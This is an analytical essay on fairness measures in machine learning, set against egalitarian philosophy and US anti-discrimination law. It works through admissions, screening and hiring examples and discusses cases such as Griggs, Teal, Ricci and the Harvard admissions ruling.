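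An organisation that doesn't decide whether to correct a gap in scores will by default use the raw scores, and so assume that the gap needs no correction. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) points out that one of Dwork and colleagues' own examples of a metric is a credit score, which is also an ordinary raw score. It adds that the difference between metric and raw score disappears in practice, because an objective metric is so hard to establish. The law may also dictate the choice. American employers, for instance, may not adjust test scores by race or sex, however strong their evidence that the scores are distorted.

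Evidence can settle part of the question, such as whether a test underestimates one group or whether clerks applied deadlines unevenly, but not whether a university should make up for bad schools or leave that to the government. Binns thinks some decision-makers faced with such questions may conclude that they should not use a machine-learning model at all. But an admissions office that goes back to reading applications by hand will still have to decide how to compare a 1450 from group A with a 1500 from group B.

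## Egalitarian and distributive principles that fit the measures less well

The university can satisfy statistical parity without admitting anyone extra from group A, however it decides to compare a 1450 from A with a 1500 from group B. It keeps the ten applicants from A who scored 1500 and cuts the intake from B to the ten who scored 1600. Forty applicants from B lose their places, which stay empty. The selection rate is then 10% in both groups, and the true positive rates nearly match too, at 15% for A and 14% for B.

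Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to the view that equality is good in itself. Anyone who holds that view must say that the university with empty places is in one respect better than the full one, even though it is better for nobody. Some luck egalitarians accept this. Hertweck and colleagues read G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin as defending equality as the best account of what justice is, even when it means levelling down, while accepting that other values can outweigh it.

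### When equality makes nobody better off

A university that has to fill its 60 places cannot level down in this way, because every place B loses goes to someone in A. The danger is greater when one group can lose a benefit without the other gaining it, as with an accurate diagnosis. Suppose a screening programme finds 80% of cancers in group B but only 60% in group A, because its developers had few scans from A. The clinic can equalise the true positive rates by raising the threshold for B until the programme finds only 60% of cancers in B. The programme then misses 20 more of every 100 people in B with cancer, and patients in A are no better off.

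Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell also use cancer screening as an example in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They accuse the field of "strict egalitarianism by default". They write that most researchers take fairness to mean narrowing the gaps between groups while keeping as much accuracy as possible. That definition doesn't favour helping A over harming B. They propose minimum rate constraints instead. The clinic might require the programme to find at least 75% of cancers in every group. Harming B doesn't help meet that requirement, so the clinic has to collect better scans from A or lower A's threshold and accept more false alarms.

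The levelling-down objection also applies to individual measures, as Fleisher's example of a college that rejects everyone shows, so it is no reason to prefer either family of measures over the other. Thomsen argues that three prominent accounts of fairness are vulnerable to objections of this kind. He holds that indirect discrimination by algorithms is bad because of the harm it causes. On this view, the clinic's original programme is bad because it misses cancers in A, and missing more cancers in B only adds to the harm.

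Supporters of parity can reply with a distinction that Derek Parfit drew. Telic egalitarians think inequality is bad wherever it occurs, even if nobody caused it. Deontic egalitarians object to it only when it comes from treating people unjustly. The philosopher Sune Holm interprets parity between groups as a deontic requirement. On this reading, supporters don't have to claim that the levelled-down result is better for anyone, or better at all. They can say that a clinic owes both groups equal treatment when it distributes diagnoses.

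The strength of this reply depends on where the injustice occurred. If the developers neglected group A when they collected scans, A's complaint is about that neglect, and withholding diagnoses from B doesn't address it. If the clinic had deliberately set a stricter threshold for A, the complaint would be about the threshold, which the clinic could lower instead of leveling down.

Parity is easier to defend as a way of finding problems than as a target. A 20-percentage-point gap in detection gives the clinic a good reason to look for the cause, whatever it then decides to do. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* accepts this use of the measures.

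### Expected benefit instead of equal rates

Another response is to keep comparing groups without requiring equality between them. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) sets out a framework for doing this that requires four choices.

The first is how much each result benefits or harms the people affected. If the decision d and the outcome y are both yes-or-no, there are four possible results, and each has a value w, with the decision as the first subscript and the outcome as the second. In admissions, w₁₁ is the value of a place to someone who graduates, and w₁₀ is its value to someone who drops out. The value of rejection is w₀₁ for someone who would have graduated and w₀₀ for someone who would not. A person's utility U is the value that applies to them, and E(U | group) is the group's average utility.

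The second choice is which groups to compare. Baumann and colleagues require that membership plausibly have at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome, which excludes groups that differ only by coincidence. The third is what they call a claim differentiator, J, a feature that justifies unequal claims. People with the same value of J have equally strong claims. The last choice is the pattern that makes a distribution just:

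- **Egalitarian:** E(U | J = j, A) = E(U | J = j, B).
- **Maximin:** no available decision rule gives the worst-off group a higher E(U).
- **Prioritarian:** no available rule gives a higher value of k·E(U | worst-off group) + E(U | better-off group), where k is greater than 1.
- **Sufficientarian:** E(U | J = j, group) ≥ t for every group, where t is a minimum level.

The standard group measures are all special cases of the egalitarian pattern. Heidari and colleagues similarly derived them from equality of opportunity. Statistical parity, for instance, is the case where a place is worth 1 to everyone, a rejection is worth 0 and nothing justifies unequal claims. Baumann and colleagues use this to show what a bank assumes when it adopts equal opportunity, the weaker test that compares only true positive rates. The bank makes three disputable assumptions: that a loan is worth the same to everyone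 who would repay it, that the bank may ignore what happens to people who default, and that equality is right even if it leaves both groups worse off.

They illustrate the framework with a new cancer drug. It cures everyone, but some patients suffer side effects that are worse, over the year considered, than living with the disease. In healthy years lost, a cure without side effects scores 0, no treatment scores −0.4 and a cure with side effects scores −0.8. A patient with probability p of avoiding side effects has an expected score of −0.8(1 − p) on the drug, which is better than no treatment only if p is above 0.5. Minority patients are more likely to get side effects because few of them took part in the trials.

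Suppose p is 0.8 for 60 of the 100 majority patients and 20 of the 100 minority patients, and 0.3 for everyone else. The table compares three ways of using the drug, each of which treats the patients with the best chances first.

| Treated: majority, minority | Average utility, majority | Average utility, minority | Equal treatment rates | Equal average utility | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
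| 60, 20 | −0.26 | −0.35 | no | no | yes |
| 40, 40 | −0.30 | −0.38 | yes | no | no |
| 20, 20 | −0.35 | −0.35 | yes | yes | yes |

The hospital in the first row treats exactly the patients who can expect to benefit. Moving 20 treatments from the majority to the minority achieves statistical parity but makes both groups worse off, because 20 majority patients lose a drug that would probably have helped them and 20 minority patients take one that will probably harm them. Changing the utilities but keeping the egalitarian pattern does not solve this, because the hospital can equalise the averages by denying the drug to 40 majority patients who would benefit.

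Baumann and colleagues suggest maximin for this case, but both the first and last rows satisfy their definition of it. The minority's average cannot rise above −0.35, so the criterion is met whenever the minority gets that much and the majority gets no less. Maximin therefore allows levelling down here without requiring it. The prioritarian sum forbids it, because it still gives some weight to the majority's utility.

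Whether a hospital satisfies sufficiency depends on where the minimum is set. A hospital that treats nobody passes if the minimum is −0.4, but no hospital can pass if it is −0.3. The principle works better when there is a natural threshold. In an example from Hertweck and colleagues, ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only 40 units. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, whereas giving five units each to eight people saves those eight.

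In admissions, maximin can require giving more places to the group whose students drop out more often, which may surprise someone who turns to it because statistical parity seems too rigid. Suppose graduating is worth 1 to a student, dropping out is worth −0.5 and rejection is worth 0. The 30–30 split then gives group B an average of 0.23 and group A only 0.14, because A's students drop out more often. To maximise the average of the worse-off group, the university has to give 39 places to A and 21 to B, which brings both averages to about 0.16.

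Those 39 places would benefit group A on average, but some would go to applicants who grew up with private tutors. Priority to the worst off usually applies to individuals. John Rawls is a partial exception because, as Hertweck and colleagues point out, he illustrated his version with the average expectations of social classes and a "representative man" at the bottom. His work therefore gives the group formulas some support, though groups A and B, unlike his classes, do not differ in wealth and position by definition.

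The new measures also affect how a decision-maker should choose within a group. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove that the rules that achieve the most for the decision-maker at each level of fairness are cutoffs on people's probability of success, set separately for each group. Earlier theorems for equal selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates gave only lower cutoffs, which accept everyone above a certain probability. With general utilities, the best rule can be an upper cutoff, which accepts people below a certain probability and rejects those above it.

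A training agency might be paid for every trainee who finds work, while its course most helps people who would struggle to find it. The agency's gain from accepting someone and that person's own gain both change linearly with the person's chance p of finding work, so a weighted sum of the two is also linear in p. The best rule accepts everyone for whom this sum is positive. If fairness to a disadvantaged group gives the trainees' gains enough weight, the sum falls as p rises, and the agency should accept the people with the lowest chances.

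This violates the merit version of individual fairness if merit means the probability of success, but not if it means how much a person would gain from the course. So an individual measure and a group measure can agree or conflict depending on what the decision-maker counts as merit, much as Binns would expect.

*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) would treat that choice as a matter of justice rather than fairness. It uses "fairness" for predictions, which should not be systematically less accurate for some people than for others, and "justice" for the principle by which an institution allocates goods, such as equality, desert, need or efficiency. It finds no conflict between the two. The distinction is useful, but it mostly relabels the disagreement without resolving it. In the admissions example, the forecasts are equally reliable for both groups, so the whole argument over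 whether to choose the 50–10 or the 30–30 split becomes one about justice.

### Claims and chances

The philosopher John Broome holds that "fairness requires that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". A person has a claim to a good when the reason for giving it to them is a duty owed to them, for example because they need it. When two equally ill patients need the same kidney, a hospital could satisfy their claims equally only by giving it to neither. Broome thinks it should still give the kidney to one of them, because satisfying claims is good even when it is unfair. This also answers the levelling-down objection, since he can accept that wasting the kidney would be fairer but still wrong. The hospital can make up for some of the unfairness by drawing lots, which gives people with equal claims equal chances.

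Holm used this idea to defend group measures. If all defendants who would not reoffend have an equal claim to release, they should have equal chances of release, and equal false positive rates across racial groups seem to ensure this. Predictive parity can similarly be read as protecting people with the same prediction. Holm prefers error rates because he thinks people's claims depend on actual outcomes, not predictions. His account is attractive because one principle explains both sides of the COMPAS dispute, so the impossibility theorems do not show that the idea of fairness is incoherent.

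Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that a ratio calculated for a group does not give each member's chance. The 30–30 split, for example, admits nearly equal shares of future graduates, 41% from A and 38% from B, but no future graduate has a chance of about 40%. In group A, those with 1450 or more are certain to get in and the rest are certain not to. Most prediction systems are deterministic in this way. Even one that drew lots could pass separate tests for race and sex while giving Black women a lower chance than anyone else.

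Holm's critics are right that equal ratios don't guarantee equal chances. But if every future graduate had the same chance of a place, the two groups' true positive rates would be equal, apart from luck. A large gap between those rates is therefore evidence that some people with equal claims had unequal chances. Castro and Loi themselves leave open a different defence, in which the claims belong to "statistical individuals", such as the average woman who would repay a loan. They admit that this defence needs much more work, and it is hard to see why a rejected applicant should care about a statistical individual's chances.

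In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro still tries to rescue Holm's main idea, by asking whether a decision depends on anything irrelevant to people's claims. Suppose a man with friends on the hospital staff wins the lottery for the kidney. The draw was fair if the losers would still have lost had they been the ones with friends there, even if the result was physically determined in advance. To apply this test to models, Castro adapts counterfactual fairness, so the proposal also depends on an untestable causal theory.

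Castro also notes that group measures give no guidance when claims differ in strength. If an applicant's claim to a place is as strong as their chance of graduating, Broome's principle suggests a lottery in which each applicant's chance of a place is proportional to their chance of graduating. In the admissions example, the chance of a place would range from 48% for a score of 1600 to 16% for a score of 1300, and B would get about 35 places and A about 25. This lottery satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the raw metric but fails both statistical parity and equal true positive rates. If the university instead adds 100 points to the scores in A before judging claims, the lottery gives each group 30 places on average. Broome's principle can therefore support either result, depending on what the university assumes about the score gap.

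### Standing as equals

All these principles concern who gets how much of something. In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued for relational egalitarianism, the view that egalitarians should care about whether people relate to one another as equals. "What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?" (Kong, 2025) applies this view to machine learning. It uses Kate Crawford's distinction between allocative harms, which deprive people of opportunities or resources, and representational harms, which reinforce the subordination of a group, for example through stereotypes.

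One of Kong's examples is machine translation. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and systems that translate "She is a doctor" into Turkish and back often produce "He is a doctor". This error doesn't deny anyone a job or a loan, so there are no selection rates to compare. Kong argues that stereotypes do harm by supporting a hierarchy, whether or not they are accurate, so the translation would be harmful even if most doctors were men.

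Anderson distinguishes three kinds of hierarchy. In a hierarchy of esteem, public stereotypes portray some groups as deserving contempt. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give some people's interests less weight, as when manufacturers design airport scanners only for male and female bodies, so that nonbinary travellers face extra searches. In a hierarchy of domination, people are subject to authority that is not accountable to them. A university could satisfy every measure in both families and still give rejected applicants no way to challenge its decisions.

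Kong gives two objections to bringing these harms back under the measures by treating respect as a good to be distributed equally. Esteem and standing are relations between people, so they cannot be divided up. And the demand for equal respect already assumes that people are moral equals, which is the relational principle. She finds the same mistake in attempts to fix image generators by balancing their output. If a model prompted for shoplifters keeps generating poor South Asian women, replacing some of them with wealthy white men misrepresents society and does little to improve how people see South Asian women.

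Structural critics also argue that the measures are too narrow. Hertweck and colleagues quote the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who writes that algorithmic fairness "does not accommodate structural injustices in its current scope" because a single metric leaves out power and social dynamics. Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) calls for a move from formal to substantive fairness.

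A study of Uber drivers, which Kong takes from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, shows what a narrow scope can miss. The study attributed women's lower earnings to experience, speed and location, and concluded that discrimination was not the cause. But harassment by customers pushes some women off the platform before they gain experience, and safety concerns keep others away from profitable areas. A similarity metric built from experience, speed and location would treat the gap as justified, as would a group measure that compared only drivers who matched on all three.

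A defender can answer that the plain comparison of men's and women's earnings did reveal the gap, and that the mistake was explaining it away. The measures also detect some of Kong's representational harms. She counts face recognition that often fails on Black women as a form of erasure, and researchers can find that failure by comparing error rates between groups. In another of her examples, language models refused to complete a sentence about Mohammed boarding a plane, but completed the same sentence about John by having him fly to Hawaii. Individual measures are meant to detect such differences in the treatment of two people who differ only in name. However, detecting a harm does not explain why it is wrong, and equal error rates would be a poor remedy if a developer achieved them by making the system worse at recognising everyone else.

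Kong wants to keep distributive equality, which she thinks explains allocative harms better. Hertweck and colleagues agree with Kasirzadeh that passing a statistical test does not prove a system just. They use the term "structural injustice" only for patterns that are detectable in a system's own data.

Relational equality also has limits. Kong says that if an insurer wrongly predicts more accidents for drivers of red cars, and no social hierarchy is involved, the problem is mainly economic. But a careful driver who pays more than an equally careful neighbour because his car is red would probably call that unfair, and consistency explains his complaint better than any account of subordination.

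## United States law: protecting individuals and protecting groups

American lawyers have argued for fifty years about whether discrimination is a wrong done to a person or a way of keeping a group subordinate. Binns's table lists anti-discrimination next to egalitarianism as a principle behind group measures, but he gives no argument for that entry beyond calling unfairness on grounds such as gender or race a subset of what egalitarians object to. Employment law is a good place to test whether anti-discrimination belongs with group measures, because it has one rule about the treatment of individuals and another that relies on group statistics. The Supreme Court has had to decide several times what happens when the two rules conflict.

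### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from refusing to hire "any individual", or treating them worse at work, because of that person's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This is disparate treatment, which European lawyers call direct discrimination. The worker has to show only that the characteristic was a motivating factor, even if the employer had other reasons too.

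An employer can commit disparate treatment through software as easily as in person. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, analyse 15 American legal actions over algorithms. One of them concerned iTutor, whose recruiting software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. (Age discrimination has its own statute, but the different limits for women and men are a textbook case under Title VII.)

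Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, entered American law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965, the company kept Black workers at its Dan River plant in the Labor Department, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job in the departments reserved for white workers. When it dropped that policy, it began requiring a high-school diploma for transfers out of the Labor Department. On the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees. In North Carolina at the time, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In a separate case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included these two.

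The lower courts found that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it anyway, because the company had never studied whether the diploma or the tests were related to the jobs. White employees without diplomas were still doing those jobs well and getting promoted. The Court held that Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

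In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) the Court made such claims harder to win. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-white workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Court replied that they had to identify the specific practice responsible, and it left them with the burden of persuasion even on the employer's justification. Congress reversed the ruling on the burden in 1991 and wrote the procedure into Title VII. It has three steps:

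1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If nobody can separate the parts of the decision process, the worker may challenge the process as a whole.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

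The exception for inseparable parts could matter a good deal for a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of features.

### Why disparate impact is not statistical parity

Only the worker's first step uses a group measure. In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019), Alice Xiang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji criticise technical papers for equating disparate impact with unequal outcomes, and disparate treatment with using a protected characteristic as a model input. These definitions omit most of what a court would have to decide.

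The "four-fifths rule" has probably encouraged the confusion. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. An agency divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and generally treats a result below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller differences can still count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they are based on very few people. Chien and colleagues note that the EEOC calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". They also write that the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in *Griggs*, which cannot be right, because *Griggs* was decided seven years before the Guidelines were adopted.

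Suppose an employer fills 60 jobs from the 200 applicants in the running example, and "graduating" now means doing the job well. The 1500 cutoff selects 10% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.2. This difference is about six standard deviations from what chance would produce, and courts usually start paying attention at two or three. Hiring 33 people from B and 27 from A would give a ratio of 0.82, which passes the four-fifths screen but does not satisfy statistical parity, which requires 30 from each.

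The workers have their evidence of impact, but the employer can show that the chance of success rises from 30% at a score of 1300 to 90% at 1600, which is far better evidence than most employers have. The workers then need an alternative that works equally well. There isn't one in the example, because success depends only on the score and exactly 60 applicants have 1500 or more, so any other choice of 60 people produces fewer good employees. The employer may therefore keep a cutoff that fails the four-fifths screen, statistical parity and equalised odds.

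How large a loss the employer must accept is debatable. With the 30–30 split, the employer loses two good employees out of 46. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, takes the strict view that the alternative must work just as well, cost included. Real prediction problems are much messier than the example, and an employer may have several models to choose from that are about equally accurate but affect groups differently. Chien and colleagues list five problems on which researchers could help investigators, the first of which is finding an equally accurate but less discriminatory algorithm.

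Congress also addressed parity directly, stating in Title VII that the statute does not require employers to give any group preferential treatment because of an imbalance in the workforce. The table compares four ways of filling the jobs, assuming that A and B are racial groups.

| Way of filling 60 jobs | Jobs for B, A | Ratio of selection rates | Good employees expected | Position under Title VII |
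|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff at 1500 | 50, 10 | 0.2 | 46 | Lawful if job-related and no equally good alternative exists |
| 50 points added in A | 40, 20 | 0.5 | 45 | Unlawful |
| Cutoff of 1550 for B, 1450 for A | 30, 30 | 1 | 44 | Unlawful |
| Lottery among all applicants | 30, 30 on average | About 1 | 34 | Probably lawful if the employer chose it in advance |

The practices in the two unlawful rows bring the selection rates closer together with little loss to the employer. They violate a separate provision on test scores, which applies no matter how good the employer's reasons are.

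### The individual in Manhart and Teal

In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court found disparate treatment because the department made female employees pay about 15% more into its pension fund than men on the same salary. Nobody in the case disputed that women live longer on average and so collect pensions for longer. But many women die younger than the average man, and Justice Stevens wrote that a true generalisation about women did not justify charging a woman more when it did not apply to her. The Court made a similar point about race in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000).

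*Manhart* is hard to reconcile with the view that anti-discrimination law corresponds to group measures, because the department's figures satisfied one such measure, equal calibration. A forecast of lifespan that ignores sex fails that measure because it will be too low for women and too high for men. The department's separate tables for men and women corrected this, but using them to set contributions broke the law. The department also argued that equal contributions would have a disparate impact on men. The Court replied that even a completely neutral practice will affect some group more than another, and that *Griggs* did not make every such difference discriminatory.

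*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) went further, because the employer's final selection rates favoured the group that complained. A state agency considered candidates for promotion to supervisor only if they had passed a written test.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.7 |

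Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. The state argued that its "bottom line" was fine because it had promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones. The Court rejected this defence five to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects each employee's opportunity to compete, and that an employer cannot make up for an unjustified barrier by treating other members of the same group well.

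Together with *Griggs*, the decision means that statistical parity is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding disparate-impact liability. An employer without parity can avoid liability if its test is job-related, while one that achieves parity overall can still be liable because of one stage in the process.

Justice Powell dissented because he thought disparate-impact claims are inherently about groups. The four employees had used their group's pass rate to bring their case, so in his view they should have had to accept the group's overall result too. The majority can answer that the pass rate was only evidence of a barrier, and that the barrier wronged each person it stopped. That answer is incomplete, because if the test had nothing to do with the job, it also stopped 53 white candidates for no good reason, and they had no disparate-impact claim. The wrong in *Teal* therefore has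 an individual victim, but it counts as discrimination only because of the test's effect on a group.

### Ricci, Harvard and Ames

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, tested 118 firefighters for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. No Black candidate scored high enough for an immediate promotion to either rank. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, so nobody was promoted. This was a clear case of levelling down, since the selection rates were equal only because they were all zero.

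Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued for disparate treatment, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled in their favour, again by five to four. The Court agreed that the pass rates were low enough to support the opening step of a disparate-impact claim. But before an employer acts because of race, it needs a strong basis in evidence that it would lose such a case, either because the test was not job-related or because the employer had refused an equally good alternative. New Haven had no such evidence. Failing the four-fifths screen is therefore a reason to investigate a test, but does not by itself justify discarding the results.

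The Court's majority presented *Ricci* as reconciling two parts of one statute. Justice Scalia thought it only postponed a worse conflict, over whether disparate-impact liability is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In a concurrence that no other justice joined, he noted that such liability makes employers look at the racial results of their policies and act on them.

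*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) concerned university admissions, which Title VII doesn't cover. The Court held that the race-conscious programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that applies to institutions with federal funding. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a university must treat applicants according to their experiences as individuals, not their race. If the groups in the running example are races, the university may not add 100 points to the score of every applicant in group A or set separate cutoffs. It may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their own life, as long as it gives credit for a quality such as that applicant's courage or determination. In practice, the ruling pushes universities from corrections based on group averages towards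 corrections based on the obstacles each applicant faced.

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected an extra requirement that several lower courts had imposed on discrimination claims by members of majority groups. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over for promotion and then demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. The appeals court required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against majorities. The Supreme Court held that Title VII gives every individual the same protection, whichever group they belong to.

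### The group-disadvantaging principle

These decisions follow the principle that legal scholars call anti-classification, which holds that the law should stop institutions from sorting people by race, sex and similar traits. Owen Fiss offered the best-known alternative in *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976). He thought judges who ask only whether a classification fits its purpose will overlook practices that classify nobody but still keep a group disadvantaged. He proposed a "group-disadvantaging principle", under which the Constitution forbids state practices that aggravate or perpetuate the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group. Such a group has an identity beyond that of its members, has long been at the bottom of society and has little political power. Black Americans were his main example.

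On this view, a white applicant who loses a place because of a preferential admissions programme may complain of being treated unfairly as an individual, but the programme does not lower the standing of white people as a group. Fiss could therefore object to Duke Power's tests and accept a programme like Harvard's.

Later writers call this idea anti-subordination. Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel, in *The American Civil Rights Tradition: Anticlassification or Antisubordination?* (2003), doubt that American courts ever simply chose one principle over the other. The rule against classifying by race doesn't itself determine which practices count as classifying. They argue that judges have often decided this by considering which practices keep groups subordinate, with results that change as politics changes. The rule looks self-sufficient but depends on judgements from elsewhere, much as Westen says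 equality does.

Group measures don't match anti-subordination well, although it is the version of anti-discrimination that sounds most like them. Statistical parity is symmetrical, so swapping the labels A and B leaves the equation unchanged. Selection rates of 40% for a subordinate group and 20% for the other group violate it as much as the reverse. Fiss's principle applies only to practices that hurt the group at the bottom, so a measure that expressed it would have to specify which group that is. It would also have to account for more than a single employer's selection rates, since subordination depends on a group's position in society as a whole.

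Some lawyers have read disparate impact as protecting some groups and not others, as Fiss might. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights wrote in 1981 that the doctrine could not sensibly apply to white men. The Office of Legal Counsel calls this wrong, citing *Ames*, but acknowledges that *Ames* was only about disparate treatment. *Griggs*, the decision that created disparate impact, also supports the Office's view. The Court wrote there that Congress had outlawed preference for any group, "minority or majority", and had not told employers to prefer less qualified people because of their origins. This position is close to the merit version of individual fairness that Joseph and colleagues formalised.

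Chien and colleagues, following Xiang and Raji, report that machine-learning research has mostly focused on anti-classification and neglected anti-subordination. Yet most of that research uses group measures. If their report is right, we can infer little about which theory of discrimination researchers hold from whether they choose group or individual measures.

### The ban on adjusting test scores

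During the 1980s, many state employment offices, encouraged by the federal employment service, reported applicants' results on a general aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group. Employers saw the same score for a Black applicant at the 80th percentile among Black test-takers and a white applicant at the 80th percentile among white test-takers. This "race-norming" is Roemer's method of comparing people by their rank within a type, with race as the type. Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2000e–2(l), an employer may not change the results of employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, whether by setting separate cutoffs or by adjusting scores.

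A group-adjusted metric does this when an employer uses it to choose people. Binns treated the adjusted metric and statistical parity as equally available ways to correct an unjust gap in scores, but American employers may not use the adjusted metric for tests. In his opening example, a man loses an interview after the employer corrects its model. The man would have a strong case if the correction had raised women's test scores.

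The ban also covers separate cutoffs for different groups, which are the usual way to satisfy a group measure, as in Hardt and colleagues' method for equalised odds. But an employer can pursue equal selection rates without changing anyone's score. It can calculate the rates for its current test and, if the gap is large, switch to a test that predicts performance equally well and produces a smaller gap. The last step of a disparate-impact claim is meant to encourage this kind of switch. An employer has no such lawful way to satisfy the adjusted metric, because the adjustment is part of the metric's definition.

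One could try to respect the adjusted metric while ignoring each applicant's group. Under the 100-point adjustment, someone from A with 1500 is at distance zero from someone from B with 1600, so they must have the same chance of a job. A rule that ignores group membership also gives everyone with 1500 the same chance. It follows that 1500 and 1600 must lead to the same chance, and by repeating the argument,

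chance(1300) = chance(1400) = chance(1500) = chance(1600),

and likewise for 1350, 1450 and 1550. The employer would be paying for a test and then almost ignoring it. (With this test alone, parity is no easier: without using group membership, any rule that prefers higher scores will select more people from B.)

The statute does not prohibit adjusting for an individual's own circumstances. An employer could give credit to someone who took an exam in a second language, as in another of Binns's examples, provided that language is not a pretext for national origin. Courts have also read the ban less strictly than its wording suggests. The FBI required 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees, and a man who managed 29 sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that different standards are lawful if they reflect physiological differences and demand the same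 level of fitness from both sexes. This in effect allows a group-adjusted metric, but the reasoning depends on bodily differences between the sexes and would not apply to a written test or to race.

This provision does not cover universities, but the Constitution and Title VI have led to the same result. The University of Michigan used to rank applicants on a 150-point scale and automatically gave 20 points to members of under-represented minorities. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), but in a companion case it allowed the university's law school to weigh race less mechanically. The *Harvard* decision has since prohibited most of what that companion case allowed.

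### Using race to design a model

A developer can use race to choose a model that doesn't take race as an input. Suppose a company trains several hiring models on features other than race, checks each one's selection rates by race and, among the equally accurate models, picks the one with the smallest gap. That model gives two applicants with the same file the same score whatever their race, but the company chose it partly for its results by race. Lawyers disagree about whether this is disparate treatment. Disparate treatment depends on intent, as Xiang and Raji point out, so whether a protected characteristic is among the inputs doesn't settle the question.

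In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman argues that anti-discrimination law does not prohibit every use of racial information and is less of an obstacle than developers assume. She thinks unequal error rates are a sign of possible unfairness, and that one good remedy is to make predictions more accurate, which may require information about race. For instance, a developer has to know people's race to find out whether a feature predicts well for one group and badly for another. Hellman distinguishes using racial information to decide which other features a model should rely on from holding people of different races to different standards.

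Pauline Kim reaches a similar conclusion in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She objects to treating all such work as affirmative action that needs special justification. She argues that a developer who removes a feature because it misrepresents Black applicants has corrected a flaw without giving anyone a preference. She reads *Ricci* narrowly, locating New Haven's mistake in taking results away from particular people who had already studied for and taken the exam. Nobody, in her view, has a comparable claim to the output of a model that a company has not yet used. The *Ricci* majority gives her some support, since it said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity.

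Both articles appeared before the *Harvard* decision, and the Office of Legal Counsel now takes a much stricter view. It holds that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, the company that picked the model with the smallest gap has discriminated against whichever group did better under the other models. But under the Office's opinion, a worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An employer could then be liable either for refusing the alternative or for adopting it because of the smaller gap. Kim's reading avoids this conflict, which is a good reason to prefer it, though the Supreme Court has not settled the question for algorithms.

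Lenders have worked with this uncertainty for decades, because fair lending law covers credit models. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. To prevent disparate treatment, firms check each of a model's features for protected characteristics, close proxies and anything without an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. Some firms sort features into green, yellow and red lists and ban the red ones. Firms then review the highest-risk models, such as those that decide who gets a loan, separately for disparate impact. So lenders examine racial patterns when they vet features and check results, but keep race out of the decision itself. Firms vary widely in how hard they search for a less discriminatory model.

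### Federal enforcement in late 2026

Disparate impact remains in the text of Title VII, and only Congress can remove it, though the courts could hold it unconstitutional. Since 2025, however, the federal government has been less willing to enforce it. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC's response includes dismissing lawsuits it had already brought.

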